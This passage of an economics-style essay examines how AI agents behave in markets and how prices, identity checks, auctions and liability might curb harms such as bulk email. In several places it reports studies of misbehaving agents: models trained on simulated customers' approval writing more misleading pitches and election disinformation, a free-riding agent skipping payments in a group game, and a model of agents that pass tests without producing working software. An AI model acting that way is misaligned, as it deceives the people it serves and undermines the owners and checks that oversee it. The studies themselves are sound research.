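Restraint that works among copies of an agent can fail when a different agent joins. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents play the game for three months, then added a fifth whose goal was to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average agent's total catch nearly halved. In some runs, the four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

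In the pool game, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually paid its share for nine rounds and skipped the last. The Gemini agents had paid exactly enough, so a single missing payment of 2 units could put everyone's savings at risk.

Competition adds another problem if owners copy whichever agents earn the most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the earnings they had measured. In a population of only six agents, all playing at one table, Qwen came to dominate. It was the model that paid the least relative to the others at its table. A player who pays less than the others finishes ahead of them whether or not the group reaches the target. At a 90 percent risk of disaster, groups chosen this way reached the target 47 percent of the time,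 compared with 76 percent for models picked at random.

The result changed when as few as seven or eight agents mixed at random across tables, and Gemini came to dominate at moderate and high risk. In a larger population, an agent that pays little also competes with agents at other tables, and may do worse than those whose groups succeed. Gemini's advantage could disappear when the pressure to copy was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models. A shared inbox is more like the single table, because all senders face the same tired reader, whether or not they hold back.

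### Training on an audience's approval

Owners can also train a model on what wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products, working from a real product description. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, commented on the pitches and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

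The trained models were tested against the untrained versions on new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for misleading claims. Although the prompts had told the models to stay truthful, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

El and Zou summarise the result as a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results are less striking.

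| Model and training | Sales gain, in percentage points above an even split | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, winning pitches only | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, with customers' comments | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with customers' comments | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |

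The 6.3 comes from the first row and the 14.0 from the second. The increase in the second row is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's misleading pitches increased by more, but its sales barely rose, so lying doesn't seem to have won the customers.

The election result also combines figures from different models. Llama gained 4.9 points of vote share, while the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation and 12.5 percent rise in populist rhetoric come from a version of Qwen that gained 2.4 points. The social media increases all come from the same model, Qwen. It gained 7.5 points of engagement, its posts encouraged harmful behaviour 16.3 percent more often, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, an increase of 188.6 percent. But when Llama had the same training, the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

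Measures of harmful behavior rose in most comparisons, which is reason enough to worry about training models on audience approval, but the size of the effect is uncertain. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar facts, misleading pitches and populism again increased on average, but election disinformation did not. They also compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change could come from the extra training rather than the audience's preferences.

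The simulated customers were a fair guide to what persuades people. In 925 comparisons, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56 percent of the time. But neither group could examine the product, return it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise invented claims. Such penalties are weakest where buyers can't check a claim or won't deal with the seller again, and where the seller costs almost nothing to set up and so has little reputation to lose.

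### Selection without any instruction

An agent's behaviour can also deteriorate when nobody trains it or tells it what the market rewards. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents answer one arithmetic question a round for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. They had no memory and received no feedback.

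In one market, an agent received 100 credits for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one credit for each token (a short piece of text) it wrote. Agents started with 1,000 credits and wrote about 309 tokens per question, so a typical agent lost about 209 credits a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, using a model to rewrite the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors with some variation.

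By the last round, the agents wrote only 160 tokens per question, and their accuracy had fallen from 37 to 10 percent. Their instructions contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The market did not reward accuracy, and the model calculates worse when it doesn't write out its working, so instructions that saved tokens also led to wrong answers. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent's instructions descended from those of a single original agent.

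Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The rewriting alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse. *Moloch's Bargain* lacked this kind of check.

The experiment used one model and one task, and few businesses would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. Its harsh prices also sped up the process, since even the final-round agents lost an average of 60 credits per question. Still, an owner who tries several sets of instructions and keeps the most profitable one is running much the same process. If an instruction to check whether a recipient wants an email uses tokens and loses sales, it may disappear within a few rounds of copying, without the owner deciding to be less considerate.

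### Whether profit keeps agents in line

The profit motive can also discourage misbehavior, because an agent that misuses its owner's resources costs the owner money. Pinter (2026) examines this argument in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, using a mathematical model of an economy. Each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and a task its owner doesn't want, such as passing performance tests without producing working software. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the agent's score on the unwanted task.

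Prices restrain these agents. If many of them neglect useful work, firms have less use for the employees who work alongside the agents, and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it.

But Pinter also assumes that neglect raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm. If a disaster would destroy half of all output, a 10 percent chance of one lowers expected profit by 5 percent, and a 60 percent chance lowers it by 30 percent. The agents' scores on the unwanted task stay the same, so useful work becomes less attractive by comparison as the danger grows. The economy can therefore settle into either little neglect or a great deal of it, depending on how much risk the agents expect.

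Firms can pay to check what their agents do, but when all firms check more, the benefit is partly offset because useful work increases and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable again. Pinter finds that people can be better off if firms together move a little spending from computing capacity to checking. No firm has enough reason to do this alone, because each treats the risk of disaster as something it can't affect.

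To see which state is more likely, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers. Their central estimates gave a single outcome with little neglect. These are only AI models' estimates of how AI agents behave, and some of their more pessimistic scenarios gave much larger losses.

The bigger problem here is that this discipline acts only on agents that stray from their owners' business. The thousand shops' email agents don't stray, so a stronger interest in profit would just make them send more email.

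Competition can favour restraint if the market penalises agents that lack it. In another market that Pilgrim and colleagues set up, tokens were free but a wrong answer cost 500 credits. The same process of bankruptcy and copying raised accuracy from 37 to 94 percent, again without any agent knowing the rule.

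## Prices, limits, identity checks and liability

Charging email agents for taking up readers' time might favour those that choose their recipients carefully, just as penalising wrong answers can favour accurate agents.

### A price on each message

In the example of the thousand shops, a message earns its sender 2 cents on average and takes 2.5 cents' worth of its reader's time. A Pigouvian price of 2.5 cents would stop the average message, but some readers are more likely to buy than others. Suppose 400 of the 500 people on each shop's list are unlikely to buy anything, 80 might, and 20 looked at the shop's products yesterday.

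| Recipients | Earnings per message | Profit per message without the charge | Profit per message with the charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 unlikely buyers | 1 cent | 0.9 cents | −1.6 cents |
| 80 possible buyers | 4 cents | 3.9 cents | 1.4 cents |
| 20 recent visitors | 14 cents | 13.9 cents | 11.4 cents |

The average is still 2 cents, and without the charge every message is worth sending. With the charge, each shop writes only to the last two groups, and the average reader spends 17 minutes a day on these emails instead of 83. If the charge is counted as a transfer, the shops and their readers together go from losing $3,000 a day to gaining $3,400. The shops would still object, because each one's daily profit falls from $9.50 to $3.40.

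The effect of a price depends on who sets it and who keeps the money. A mail provider that wanted to maximize revenue would charge just under 0.9 cents, because the shops would still send everything at that price. It would collect about $4.50 a day from each shop, compared with $2.50 at a price of 2.5 cents. The provider would take almost half of the shops' profit, and inboxes would be as full as before.

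If readers keep the money, they are compensated for their time, but people could open thousands of unused accounts to collect it. A government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, though it would have to estimate what readers' time is worth, which varies from person to person.

The charge also stops some messages that people want, because it reflects the burden a message puts on its reader but not the benefit. A volunteer who warns 2,000 neighbours about contaminated water would have to pay $50 and would earn nothing.

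### Postage for email

In *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail*, Dwork and Naor proposed in 1992 that a sender's computer should have to spend time solving a puzzle before sending each message. The puzzle would be fairly hard to solve but easy to check. One of their puzzles is to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime. If the prime is 23 and the remainder is 13, one answer is 6, because 6 × 6 = 36 and 36 − 23 = 13. With a prime hundreds of digits long, finding the answer takes a thousand or more multiplications, while checking it takes one. The puzzle depends on the message and its recipient, so a sender can't reuse the answer.

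Requiring senders to do computing work instead of paying a fee needs no bank or billing system, but everything spent on the computing is wasted. If the shops spent 2.5 cents on computing for each message still worth sending, this would total $2,500 a day, and the combined gain would fall from $3,400 to $900.

The puzzles also penalise people with slow computers. Later designs depended more on memory speed, which varies less between computers than processor speed does. One such puzzle, in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, took only about four times as long on a television set-top box as on a workstation whose processor ran at 13 times the speed.

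Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton raised a more damaging objection in 2004. They calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable and, separately, to hold back spammers who use hijacked computers, and got similar answers. Using records from a large internet provider, they then found that puzzles this hard would prevent many legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of email.

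If an hour on a rented processor costs 5 cents, a 2.5-cent stamp takes half an hour to compute. A small office with one such processor can therefore send 48 emails a day, while a spammer with a million hijacked computers can send 48 million at the expense of the computers' owners.

Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 that senders with a good reputation could receive easier puzzles. But a provider that knows senders' reputations can also use them to filter mail, as the large providers did. According to Nakamoto, a tutorial site about cryptocurrency, those filters made computed stamps unnecessary.

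A refundable deposit is better for the volunteer. In the 2006 proposal by Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, a stranger must put up a deposit to send a message, and the reader decides whether to keep it. Suppose the deposit is 5 cents. If readers keep it for 80 percent of messages to unlikely buyers, those messages cost the shop an average of 4 cents each, and it stops sending them. If they keep it for 10 percent of messages to recent visitors, those messages cost an average of half a cent each. Almost nobody would keep the volunteer's deposit. Senders decide what to send using what they know about their own messages, and readers don't have to judge a message before it arrives.

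The weakness is that a reader always gains by keeping the deposit, and if everyone keeps it, it becomes a 5-cent stamp. LinkedIn's version avoids this. Paying members spend a credit to message a stranger and get it back if the stranger replies within 90 days. The recipient can't keep the credit, so they have no financial reason to withhold a reply. No major email provider has adopted stamps or deposits. A deposit is easier to introduce on one company's network than in email, where many providers would have to agree.

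### Paying to crawl and paying to apply

Websites have recently begun to charge crawlers. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system in which a site's owner can let a crawler in for free, block it or charge a fixed price for each page it requests. If there is a price, the crawler receives it with the code 402 ("payment required"), which web software had rarely used. The crawler can then repeat the request and agree to pay. It can also state the most it will pay in its first request. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site.

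Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, see a Pigouvian logic in charging crawlers, because crawlers then pay for a cost they impose on others. That is only partly right, because a site can charge far more than the cost. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) assumes that crawlers would pay about 2 cents for a typical article, since most publishers have no transactions to learn from yet. If building a page costs a site 0.02 cents, that price is a hundred times the cost. An assistant that needs to read 20 pages would have to pay 40 cents. It would pay that to save its user $3 worth of time, but not to save a minute worth 30 cents, even though the visit would cost the sites only 0.4 cents.

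Cloudflare is moving away from charging per visit. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, calls crawling "a crude measure of value", since an AI service may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes a newer scheme in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's work, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. This may pay writers more fairly, but it does less to reduce server overload, because a crawler that fetches a page and never uses it pays nothing. Publishers also have to trust AI companies to report their use accurately.

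| Scheme | What the buyer pays for | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | Each page fetched | Private beta since July 2025 |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | Each reported use of a publisher's work | Beta since September 2026 |
| Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway | Each use of an online service by an agent | Closed beta for eligible American buyers and sellers |
| TollBit's paywall | Each page fetched | In use on several thousand sites |

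Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway lets businesses charge AI agents a small fee in a digital currency pegged to the dollar (Grigera Naón, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, 2026). Its first users include Stocktwits, a network for investors (Cloudflare, *Monetization Gateway beta*, 2026). Google and Microsoft have their own payment schemes, which Southern (2026) compares in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*.

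So far, few sites earn much. TollBit's chief executive told Digiday that nearly 20 percent of its almost 7,000 sites had made money, from hundreds of dollars to tens of thousands a month (*The Washington Post’s Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money*). In the first half of 2026, TollBit detected over 22 billion visits by AI scrapers and sent about 2.6 billion of them to its paywall (*Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free*). That source doesn't give the number that paid.

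Large publishers usually negotiate directly with AI companies. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) counts about 280 licensing deals of all kinds by April 2026. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear doubt that such deals will fully replace publishers' lost income. All three work for Cloudflare, which wants to sell publishers an alternative.

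A cheaper fix is to prevent useless visits. Conroy reports that more than half of the requests from well-behaved crawlers are for pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI now pays for hints about when pages change (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). This saves both sides money and doesn't require calculating a Pigouvian price.

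Fees for applications and submissions are older and better established. Since 2019, workers on the freelance site Upwork have paid for the credits they need to apply for jobs. IJCAI-ECAI, an AI research conference, charged $100 for each paper submitted to its 2026 meeting, to support reviewers. It waived the fee only if none of a paper's authors appeared on any other submission, so the fee still applied to a student's only paper if a supervisor who co-wrote it was on another one. Shahidi and colleagues expect social networks to charge for posts as well. X tried a mild version in 2023, charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post.

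### Limits, and whom to count

A price makes each message more expensive but doesn't set how many arrive. Suppose a server can handle 100 messages an hour, and its owner sets a price meant to keep traffic at 90. If demand is slightly higher than expected, 99 arrive and the average delay is an hour instead of six minutes. A limit of 90 avoids that. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that under this kind of uncertainty, limits work better than prices when damage rises steeply compared with the benefit of extra use. But a limit doesn't favour the most valuable messages unless senders can trade their places.

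Voluntary limits are weak. TollBit found that 30 percent of AI scraping in the last quarter of 2025 violated a site's robots.txt file (Digiday). Sites and mail providers therefore enforce their own limits. A common limit allows each visitor, say, 10 requests a second and lets the visitor save up to 100 unused requests for busy moments.

Such a limit only works if the site can identify which requests come from the same principal. If a mail provider lets each agent send 500 messages a day, a principal who wants to send 50,000 can run 100 agents. The provider needs to count messages by principal, but it usually sees only accounts and internet addresses, and a principal can easily get more of both.

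A limit on each sender can fail to prevent harm from many senders together, even when every sender's messages are counted correctly. Google has stricter rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses, including a requirement to offer one-click unsubscribing. If a thousand shops each send 500 a day, none of them reaches that threshold, though together they send half a million.

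### Agents that sign their requests

A name in a request proves little, because any program can call itself Google's crawler. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, addresses this with digital signatures. The company that operates an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its website. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site receiving the request uses the public key to check that it came from that company and that nobody has changed the signed parts. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl already relies on this method, since Cloudflare has to know whom to bill. According to *terms.txt*, a working group of the internet's main standards body adopted the proposal in September 2026. It is not yet a finished standard, and agents are not required to sign their requests.

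The signature identifies the operator, not the user. If a million people use the same operator's agents, a site that limits the operator limits them all together, and one heavy user can spoil access for the rest. *terms.txt* suggests adding a user pseudonym that differs from site to site. A newspaper could then recognise a subscriber's agent and count its visits without learning the subscriber's name, and two newspapers couldn't compare records to find shared customers. But the service that issues the pseudonyms would probably learn which sites each person's agent visits.

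The code for these checks added less than a millisecond per request in tests. Money and control are bigger obstacles than speed. *terms.txt* notes that every system that currently enforces terms of access routes traffic through an intermediary, and more than a fifth of the web already sits behind Cloudflare. The Internet Governance Project's commentary *Cloudflare declares content independence* (2025) treats the company's scheme as a form of data enclosure, a term that refers to the fencing-off of common land. Someone with a single agent and no company behind it may also find it hard to gain a site's trust.

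### Proof of personhood

Pseudonyms limit a principal only if that person can't get many of them. Shahidi and colleagues therefore discuss proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a real person with no other account, ideally without revealing who that person is. In the best-known system, run by the World Foundation, a device photographs a person's iris and turns the pattern into a code. If the code is new, the person receives a credential to use online.

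Worldcoin's iris scans could stop one person from posing as a thousand, but they may seriously harm privacy. People can't change their irises if the data is stolen, as they could a password. Kenya suspended the scans in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt in 2024. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects even to systems that reveal no names. People who can have only one identity may have to use it for everything, instead of keeping their jobs, politics and health in separate accounts. A government or employer can then demand to see all of their activity at once.

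People may also rent out their credentials. A credential that lets its holder send 500 emails a day, at a profit of 1.9 cents each, is worth up to $9.50 a day to someone who wants to send more than their own credential allows. Many people would accept that amount for a credential they aren't using.

Government identity documents are another option, and European Union law requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A site could use the wallet to check someone's age or to make sure it counts each person only once. But neither wallets nor iris scans would help with the thousand shops, because each shop has a different real owner.

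### Changing the rule that creates a race

Sometimes the simplest remedy is to stop rewarding the behaviour. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued for doing this on stock exchanges in their 2015 paper *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Exchanges handle orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so being a millionth of a second faster can be worth a lot.

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a contract for $100, and public news then makes it worth $101. The firm tries to withdraw its offer while nine equally fast firms try to accept it. The first message to arrive wins, so the seller loses the dollar nine times out of ten. It covers these losses by charging ordinary investors a wider spread. Any of the ten firms could win every time by buying a faster connection, so they all buy one, and their chances end up the same as before.

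Budish and colleagues tested this on the E-mini and SPY, whose prices should move together. Between 2005 and 2011, competition cut the duration of a typical gap between the two prices from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed. They estimated the total profit available from these gaps at about $75 million a year for this pair alone.

They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries out all trades at a single price. When news arrives, the ten firms have time to see it, and those that want the contract must outbid one another. That pushes the price to nearly $101, and the seller gets the dollar. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the auction, which happens about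 one time in a thousand.

Later work measured the race more directly. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, which included the failed attempts to trade that ordinary records omit. In results published in 2022, they reported about one race a minute for a typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies. Most races were over within a few hundred-thousandths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of wins and losses. The average prize was only about £2, but the researchers estimated that removing the races would make trading about 17 percent cheaper and, assuming other markets resemble London, that races cost investors around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

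No country requires frequent batch auctions for ordinary share trading. The exchange company Cboe offers them alongside normal trading in Europe and the United States. Taiwan's stock exchange long used batches lasting several seconds but switched to continuous trading in 2020. One obstacle to adoption is that an exchange using batch auctions can lose business to competitors that trade continuously. Budish and two other economists also point out that exchanges sell fast connections and data feeds, which would bring in less money if speed stopped mattering.

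Sellers of driving tests and concert tickets could accept requests all day and then draw lots, instead of giving slots to whoever clicks first. A bot's speed would then give it no advantage. But a lottery rewards extra entries, so the seller would still have to check who is entering. If 1,000 learners each enter once for 100 tests, and a reseller enters 1,000 times under false names, the reseller can expect to win 50 of them.

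### Cheaper bargains and better markets

Agents may also make bargaining easier. Stopping one shop's emails to one reader is worth 0.6 cents a day, or about $2.19 a year. If each side spent ten minutes reaching a deal, their time would be worth $6 in total, so nobody bothers. Two agents might reach the deal for a few cents. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cut such transaction costs sharply, because they can search, negotiate and check compliance very cheaply. The "Coasean" in their title refers to Ronald Coase's argument about bargaining.

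It still matters who starts with the right, because paying shops to stop writing to readers would attract more shops. If shops must instead pay for permission to write, and bargaining is easy, the result is much the same as a Pigouvian price that each reader sets.

Agents could also make some better markets practical. A method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962 matches people to jobs using ranked lists. Each applicant applies to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and an employer may drop someone it was keeping for someone better. When the process ends, no unmatched worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Few job markets use this method because hardly anyone will rank a thousand employers. An agent could rank them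 by its owner's preferences, and the owner would submit one private list instead of dozens of tailored letters.

Shahidi and colleagues describe ways agents could make markets worse. If an agent can write a custom letter for every vacancy, employers may be overwhelmed with applications, as they were on the freelance site. Sellers may also make prices harder to compare in order to defeat agents that shop around. The chapter is mostly economic reasoning and leaves the overall effect on people's welfare to later research.

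A lot may depend on whose agent does the bargaining. The chapter distinguishes agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors and which may steer them towards what the platform wants to sell. Rothschild argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that if large platforms stop outside agents from communicating freely with sellers, the platforms will keep much of the gain. But he grants that closed platforms are popular partly because they carry less risk, including from fraud and bad actors. An open market would need other ways to reduce those risks.

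Jurcys and Fenwick propose that agents acting for writers and AI companies negotiate over the use of copyrighted work. They expect such agents to fail to coordinate, come into conflict and collude, so they want legal rules and continuous monitoring built into the market. As with the better job market, nobody has tested this proposal at scale.

### Separate markets for agents

If agents' deals go wrong, it may help to contain the damage. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether somebody designed them or they grew without a plan, and by how easily events inside them affect the outside world. They expect a large, unplanned economy that easily affects the outside world unless people act to prevent it. A flash crash there could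 spread to ordinary businesses.

One proposal is to give agents their own currency. Suppose two assistants want the same hotel room for their users. One gives way and receives some of the currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. If all users' assistants started with equal amounts, a rich user couldn't win every time. Regulators could control how people exchange the currency for dollars and slow the exchange in a crisis, much as a circuit breaker pauses share trading.

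Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because the things agents buy, such as hotel rooms, are in the real world. No single company can seal the economy either, because that depends on what everyone else allows. They also worry about inequality, because in early studies more capable assistants got better deals for their users, and a small advantage would add up over thousands of negotiations a day.

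A separate currency limits financial losses better than it protects people's time. iLands had its own currency, but its agents still emailed strangers because strangers were their customers. For people who receive such emails, the agents' access to email matters more than the currency the agents use.

### Liability when each share is tiny

The readers could also sue. Each reader loses $25 worth of time a day, or $9,125 a year, but each shop causes only about $9 of that. Nobody would go to court for $9, and it is hard to show that a shop owner was careless for doing what every other shop does.

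American courts faced a related problem with DES, a drug that many companies sold to pregnant women. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later, and they usually couldn't prove whose pills their mothers had taken. In 1980, California's highest court ruled in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* that each company should pay in proportion to its share of the market, unless it could show that its product had not caused the injury.

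If courts applied that rule to the shops, and all 500 readers sued together, each shop would owe about $4,560 a year, or 2.5 cents a message, the same as the Pigouvian price. But a court would first have to decide that sending the emails was wrongful, and most American courts have been reluctant to use market shares outside the DES cases. Those cases also involved a different difficulty, because the daughters didn't know which company had made the pills, whereas the readers know who emailed them.

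Dividing the harm by market share also undercharges senders when the server is congested. At 95 messages an hour, an equal share of the total delay is 12 minutes per message, but one more message would delay the others by almost five hours in total. A sender who paid only an equal share would have far too little reason to send fewer messages.

It may be more practical to place duties on the company that can most easily prevent the harm. PawLogic could change the limits for every iLands agent at once, which no reader or individual owner could do. A platform's operator can also add up effects that no single owner sees. Existing rules cover only parts of the problem.

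| Rule | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US CAN-SPAM Act | Senders of marketing email must stop when a recipient opts out | In force |
| EU rules on electronic marketing | Senders need consent for most marketing email to individuals | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms must assess and reduce certain risks to society, including from automated manipulation | In force |
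| EU product liability directive | Makers of defective software must pay for certain harms even if they were not careless | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI liability directive | Courts would have made it easier to prove claims about harm from AI | Withdrawn in 2025 |

Shahidi and colleagues call the product liability directive the most advanced attempt so far to deal with responsibility for such systems. It would do little for the readers, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not five seconds of wasted time. The email agents aren't defective either, since each does what its owner wants. The consent rule fits much better, because it makes the sender responsible for getting permission and applies to every message, including the first.

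### Taxes on AI activity

A government can tax AI without proving who harmed whom. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to do so: to discourage harmful activity, to share AI's gains and costs more evenly, and to pay for oversight. Governments already know how to collect taxes, and companies know how to pay them. But lawmakers would have to define AI activity in a way that can be measured, and companies could move some of it to places with lower taxes.

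The measures already adopted concern data centres. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Ohio's utility regulator has adopted a billing rule that makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less, so that other customers don't have to cover the cost of unused power lines. US Senators Bernie Sanders, Mark Kelly and Elizabeth Warren have each proposed ways to make AI companies contribute more, but none has been adopted.

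A general tax on AI would be a poor way to protect inboxes. If the computing behind an email costs 0.1 cents, a 10 percent tax adds a hundredth of a cent, while the reader loses 2.5 cents. The tax would have to be 2,500 percent to match that loss, and it would apply equally to harmless programs, such as one that summarises medical records.
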